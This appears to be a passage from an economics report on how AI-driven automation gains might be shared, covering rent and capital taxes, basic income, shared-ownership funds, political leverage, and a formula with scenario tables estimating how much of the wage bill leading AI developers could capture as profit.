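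A tax on rents avoids much of this problem. The cloud provider in the earlier example would have built its data centre for 2 dollars an hour per chip and was charging 5. If a tax took half of the extra 3 dollars, the provider would keep 3.50 and still have built it. OpenAI seems to favour something like this. Jackson and Kanik quote its 2026 call for higher taxes on capital gains at the top and on corporate income, or for targeted measures on sustained returns from AI. They also quote Amodei, who said in 2025 that the solution would "involve taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. But it is hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. Early investors in Anthropic, for example, made enormous gains but could have lost everything.

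Under full automation, Albrecht's objection no longer applies, because there are no wages left for the tax to reduce, but the tax would slow growth. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year after depreciation and owners reinvest 80 percent of what they keep, so the economy grows by 16 percent a year. A 50 percent tax on capital income, paid out to people who spend all of it, would cut growth to 8 percent, while a 10 percent tax would cut it only to 14.4 percent. The higher tax pays people five times as much at first, but after about 28 years the lower one pays more each year. Slower growth therefore gives people who own nothing a good reason to prefer a moderate tax to a high one, but with no tax they would receive nothing, however fast the economy grew.

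O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who wrote *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, are post-growth economists. They think rich countries should pursue wellbeing and sustainability instead of GDP, so they don't regard slower growth as a drawback. Along with a wealth tax, a basic income and caps on resource use, they want societies to favour AI tools that people control rather than agents that act by themselves. Favouring such tools would directly reduce the replacement of workers, but customers would give up some of the savings from automation.

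Capital flight is a problem for any country that acts alone. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative accounting unless governments cooperate, because capital moves much more easily than workers do. Taxing the profits is even harder for countries without their own AI industry. If agents take over calls from a call centre in Manila, for example, the profits arise abroad, where the Philippine government can't easily tax them. In Growiec and colleagues' model, inequality inside such a country may even look lower, but only because the highest incomes have moved abroad.

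A tax on consumption would still reach foreign companies' sales to local customers, and at a constant rate it doesn't discourage investment. But poorer people spend more of their income, so the tax falls hardest on them unless the government gives the money back. It could also miss most of the economy after full automation, if much of what machines produced went into building more machines.

### Giving people cash or shares

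Most of these taxes reduce inequality only if governments spend the money well. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Paying 1,000 dollars a month to about 260 million American adults would cost roughly 3.1 trillion dollars a year, or 12 percent of national income. A 2 percent tax on the fortunes of American billionaires would raise about 170 billion dollars, or around 670 dollars per adult. Growiec and colleagues report that basic income experiments have mostly found small effects on how much people work, although no country has adopted a permanent basic income.

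Universal basic capital gives people a share in the income from capital instead of a fixed payment. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman (2025) in which large firms would hand over some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters abroad wouldn't reduce it. People couldn't sell their supershares or accumulate more, to keep ownership from becoming concentrated again.

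Growiec and colleagues prefer basic capital, or a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. Basic capital grows with the economy automatically, and it is the only policy they compare that makes ownership itself more equal. It also insures people against uncertainty about AI, since the payments rise only if owners do well. But if firms expected to give up more shares every year, investors would pay less for new companies, much as if the government had announced a tax.

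A fund that owned only AI developers would pay very little unless those developers came to dominate the economy. If Anthropic earned 72 billion dollars a year, roughly the profit needed to justify its first-day share price, a 10 percent stake would pay each American adult about 28 dollars a year. A tenth of all American capital income would pay each adult about 3,900 dollars a year, assuming capital receives 40 percent of national income. A fund that owns shares across the whole economy is also safer when nobody knows which companies will succeed.

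### Whether governments would still share the gains

Taxes, shared ownership and competition law all require a government that wants to use them. Hadshar points out that governments have economic reasons to serve their citizens, besides their duty to do so. Healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided most of the revenue, those reasons would weaken and governments might mostly serve the companies. Citizens would also lose some of their means of protest, since an insurer that uses agents to handle claims can ignore a strike by claims handlers.

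*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the related argument that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's work, and that people could gradually lose the influence this gave them without anyone seizing power. Growiec and colleagues cite the paper for one way this could happen, in which competition for profits and market share pushes companies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems. Each choice could make sense for the company making it.

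The main reply is that political rights don't depend on having a job. Hadshar concedes that voters, the media and civil society would try hard to keep their power, that most people stand to lose if power becomes concentrated, and that ordinary regulation might be enough to redistribute the gains. Retired people offer partial evidence for this, since few of them work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote. But younger voters expect to grow old and want the same benefits, and taxes on their wages fund much of the spending. People replaced by agents would have to persuade owners or outvote them, while owners could spend some of their gains on lobbying. Hadshar also worries that AI could advance so quickly that elections would be too infrequent to matter.

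Workers still have economic leverage because most American national income goes to employees and agents have replaced few people so far. A law passed soon would have more of that leverage behind it than one passed after large-scale replacement.

Even after a law to offset the concentration passed, owners of capital would have reasons to weaken it. Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for basic income payments that grow more slowly than capital income. If the economy grew by 16 percent a year and the payments by 3 percent, the payments' share of the economy would halve about every six years, even if no one voted to abolish them.

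The choice of tax also affects political power. A government that raised most of its revenue from two or three AI developers would find it hard to regulate them, because it would need their money. A public fund with shares in thousands of companies would avoid that problem, but it would give officials a great deal of control over the economy. Hadshar warns that measures against powerful companies can make it easier for officials to seize power. Competition law would leave a government with several developers to buy from and tax. Korinek and Vipra support it partly because they think the firms that control very capable AI would gain power far beyond their markets.

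## How large the developers' share could become

Five numbers determine how much income a few AI developers could collect from work that people are now paid to do:

developers' profit = W × a × p × f × m

W is the wage bill, the total employers spend on pay and benefits in a year. Agents take over a share a of it, and firms pay p for agents per dollar of wages saved. The leading developers receive a share f of that spending and have a share m of that revenue left after paying for compute, staff and research. For the insurer that replaced an $80,000 claims handler with a $20,000 agent, p is 0.25.

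If the wage bill W is 100, every result is a percentage of it. In a low case, agents take over a fifth of paid work at 30 percent of its old cost (a = 0.2, p = 0.3). Employers stop paying 20 in wages and spend 6 on agents, so they and their customers keep 14. If the leading developers receive 60 percent of the 6 and keep half of that as profit, they earn 1.8.

In a high case, agents take over 80 percent of paid work at 90 percent of its old cost. If total wages were 100, employers would stop paying 80 in wages and spend 72 on agents. If the leading developers receive 90 percent of the 72 and keep 60 percent of that as profit, they earn about 39, while the firms that deploy the agents and their customers keep the 8 saved on labor.

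American pay and benefits come to roughly $16 trillion a year, about half of GDP. The low case would therefore give developers about $290 billion a year, slightly more than Nvidia would earn in a year at the pace of its latest quarter. The high case would give them about $6.2 trillion, or 19 percent of GDP.

### Values for the four positions

None of the four camps has published a full set of values, so the values in the table are rough estimates based on their arguments. The last three columns show how the wages that workers lose are divided.

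| Position | a | p | f | m | Leading developers' profit | Their costs and other suppliers | Deploying firms and customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few developers dominate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 8 |
| Owners in general gain | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 21.6 | 56 |
| Competition spreads the gains | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 36 |
| Human work stays necessary | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1 |

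People who expect a few developers to dominate must assume that every value is high. They can explain a high p and f by the lack of a close rival, and a high m by enormous sales. But agents alone probably couldn't do 80 percent of paid work, because management, professional, sales and office occupations employ only 62 percent of American workers, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Robots would have to make up the difference.

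If the gains go to owners in general, workers lose just as much, but developers earn about a sixteenth as much. The value for f is close to today's. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August and cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. The value for m is close to Anthropic's best adjusted margin this year, 19 percent. Chip makers, cloud providers and the owners of deploying firms receive most of the rest.

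If competition spreads the gains, p is 0.1, which covers an agent's running cost and some research. Open-weight models hold down f. Their suppliers would also need compute, and there is plenty outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though it thinks they may capture a much larger share within a few years. The low m matches the view of the investor Dan Niles. After Anthropic's listing, he said that price competition was increasing and the two leading developers' margins were dropping, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*.

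For those who expect human work to stay necessary, a is about 4.6 percent, Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks affected, and p is high because he expected small savings on each task. The best value for a depends on how much labor the last few human tasks still need. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI could do only about 1 percent of American jobs entirely without significant oversight, but could do 90 to 99 percent of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of employment. If the remaining work needs a person on site all day, a is closer to 0.01, but if one person can do what remains of ten jobs, it is closer to 0.25.

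Developers earn more in the last row than in the row above it, even though agents replace an eighth as much work. A developer's shareholders could therefore prefer slow automation with little competition to fast automation with heavy competition.

### Which factor matters most

Doubling any of the factors doubles the profit, so each factor's importance depends on how much it can vary. In the table, f varies by a factor of about 2, p by a factor of 9, and a by a factor of 16. Only m can fall below zero, as it did for Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

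If costs stay the same, raising the price also increases profit by a larger percentage than the price. In the low case, developers charge 30 cents per dollar of wages and spend 15 cents supplying the work. If they could charge 90 cents with the same costs, they would keep 75 cents instead of 15, and their profit would rise from 1.8 to 9. Raising a from 0.2 to 0.8 would increase profit only to 7.2, and raising f to 0.9 would increase it only to 2.7.

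High values for a and p are also hard to combine, because displaced workers compete with agents by accepting lower pay. Jackson and Kanik object to calculations that hold wages fixed, because firms would then buy no AI at any price above the wage and replace everyone at any price below it. In their model, wages change with the price of AI.

This matters most for the high case, in which developers spend 36 cents to replace a dollar of wages. If pay for the same work fell by half, developers could charge at most 50 cents per dollar of the old wage. Their profit would fall from 39 to about 10, unless their costs fell too. Developers could collect 39 only if displaced workers found other work that paid about as well as before, so that they didn't undercut the agents.

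### Where developers are today

In October, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion. Together, these equal about 0.8 percent of American pay and 0.4 percent of American GDP. Both percentages overstate how much American pay has moved to the two companies, because many of their customers are abroad and many have replaced no workers. These figures are also revenue, while the formula gives profit, and neither company made a profit in the third quarter.

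World output is about $120 trillion a year, according to Fortune (2026), so the two run rates come to about 0.1 percent of it. Hadshar observes that no company today earns 1 percent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about fifteenfold to reach that. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, proposed that AI firms promise in advance to donate part of any "windfall profits", with 1 percent of world output as a rough threshold.

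Developers could earn profits on that scale only by replacing workers worldwide. If workers receive about half of world output, the world wage bill is roughly $60 trillion. The low case would then give the leading developers about $1.1 trillion in total. If three developers shared it equally, each would earn less than 0.4 percent of world output, compared with about 6.5 percent in the high case.

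Forecasts for 2030 are closer to the low case. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $636 billion that year, while William Blair, another investment bank, expects $414 billion. Goldman Sachs was the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic. OpenAI has told investors it aims for $446 billion. Goldman Sachs's forecast and OpenAI's target add up to almost $1.1 trillion. If all of that came from replacing workers at 30 percent of their wages, and the two companies received 60 percent of what customers spent on agents, agents would have to replace about a tenth of the world's paid work by 2030.

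Extrapolating from recent growth gives much larger figures. You and Bye calculate that if the developers' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the world economy in about six years, though they call this "not really a reasonable forecast". At that pace, the two companies would pass the low case's worldwide revenue of $2.2 trillion within three years and the high case's $39 trillion in a little over five. Long before then, they would have to replace most paid work or sell something other than replacements for workers.

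Share prices suggest that investors don't expect the high case. Asianet Newsable puts Anthropic's value at $1.8 trillion and OpenAI's at $1.27 trillion. To be worth that much at 25 times yearly profit, the two companies would need to earn about $123 billion a year, or 0.8 percent of American pay. The high case's American profits alone would be worth about $155 trillion at the same multiple. Even if those profits were ten years away and investors wanted a 10 percent yearly return, they would be worth about $60 trillion today, so a 5 percent chance of earning them would be worth about as much as both companies are now. But share prices might also be this low because investors expect governments to tax most of those profits, or other developers to take much of them.

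### Published estimates

The closest published estimate is that AI owners would receive about 13 percent of output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) divides the economy into a routine half, where robots replace workers, and a cognitive half, where AI eventually does up to 99 percent of the tasks. The owners of the AI models collect rent equal to a quarter of the value the cognitive half produces. If their rent rises as automation spreads, it reaches about a quarter of all output, and it approaches half in the most extreme version.

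Wossnig's result is far above the low case, in which developers' profit is about 0.9 percent of American GDP, because his AI owners earn their margin on much more business. In his model the margin applies to about half the economy, and no rival or open-weight model takes a share. In the low case, leading developers receive less than 2 percent of GDP in revenue. His margin is the lower of the two, at 25 cents of each dollar compared with 50 in the low case.

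He based the 25 percent on American firms' markups and calls it illustrative. He notes that the rent will last only if the market stays concentrated.

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that AI companies could capture almost half of current wages in developed countries. It starts from the 46 percent of American wages that go to jobs people could do entirely remotely. Developers would collect all of that only if they replaced every worker in those jobs, charged the full old wage, and shared none of the money with other firms. The figure is revenue rather than profit, because BlueDot subtracts no costs. With the low case's values for p, f and m, replacing the same workers would give developers a profit of about 4 percent of wages.

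Anthropic's own figure is larger still. Fortune reported in August that the company was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year. That is the revenue it could earn by supplying the entire market, not a sales forecast. It equals about half of the world's wages.

Korinek and colleagues provide better-grounded values for a and p. Their paper, which Anthropic's research institute published, has three scenarios for 2030. In each, they multiply the share of work that AI affects by how widely firms use AI and by how much of that use replaces workers instead of assisting them. In the extreme scenario, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 27 percent of the wage bill. The table combines each scenario with the low case's values for f and m.

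| Scenario for 2030 | a | p | Spending on automated work | Leading developers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.02 | 0.74 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Substantial | 0.09 | 0.64 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Extreme | 0.27 | 0.45 | 12.1 | 3.6 |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply that a would be about 0.08 in 2030. The last column is not their result; they assume competition keeps prices equal to costs, so developers in their model earn no rent.

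Some economists try instead to infer the size of the coming boom from how much AI firms are investing. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* cautions that one such estimate needs strong assumptions, including some about market power. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to developers' profits, because market power largely determines p, f and m.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only work people are now paid to do, so it leaves out new output. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, American GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers together earn about as much as they would have without AI (0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.59, compared with 0.60), while capital owners' income rises by about 80 percent. Most of the owners' gain therefore comes from new output. Developers with market power could collect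 some of that gain too.

Falling prices can raise or lower developers' revenue. If the price of agents' work halves and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy about 41 percent more of it and spend about 29 percent less. With an elasticity of 2, they buy four times as much and spend twice as much. The formula assumes that agents do only as much work as the people they replaced, so it understates developers' revenue in both cases.

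Developers could also collect some of the savings by competing with the firms that deploy their agents, for example by selling insurance or legal advice themselves. In the low case, deploying firms and their customers keep 14. If developers captured a tenth of that, they would gain 1.4, nearly doubling their profit.

Reinvested profits can turn a modest share of income into a large share of ownership. In Wossnig's model, when foreigners own the AI and the country doesn't tax their 13 percent rent, they use it to buy the country's companies and end up with about 70 percent of its capital. He warns that this result depends partly on the assumption that they can spend the money only on that country's assets. When the AI's owners live in the country, ownership doesn't move abroad, but the Gini coefficient for wealth ends at 0.60 instead of 0.54.

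Hadshar describes an extreme version, in which a company with a monopoly on AI outgrows the rest of the world. If its income started at 1 percent of world output and grew by 30 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent, its income would equal everyone else's combined in about 20 years. She notes many complications that make this less likely, including that the company would have to keep its monopoly for the whole period.

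Developers can also gain control that doesn't appear in their income. Suppose each developer's share of the work that agents do equals its share of spending on them. If competition spreads the gains, as in the third row of the table of positions, the leading developers would earn a profit of only 0.2 percent of the wage bill, but their models would do 16 percent of all paid work. The insurer would pay very little for its claims-handling agents, but a developer's change to its model could still alter how thousands of insurers settled claims.
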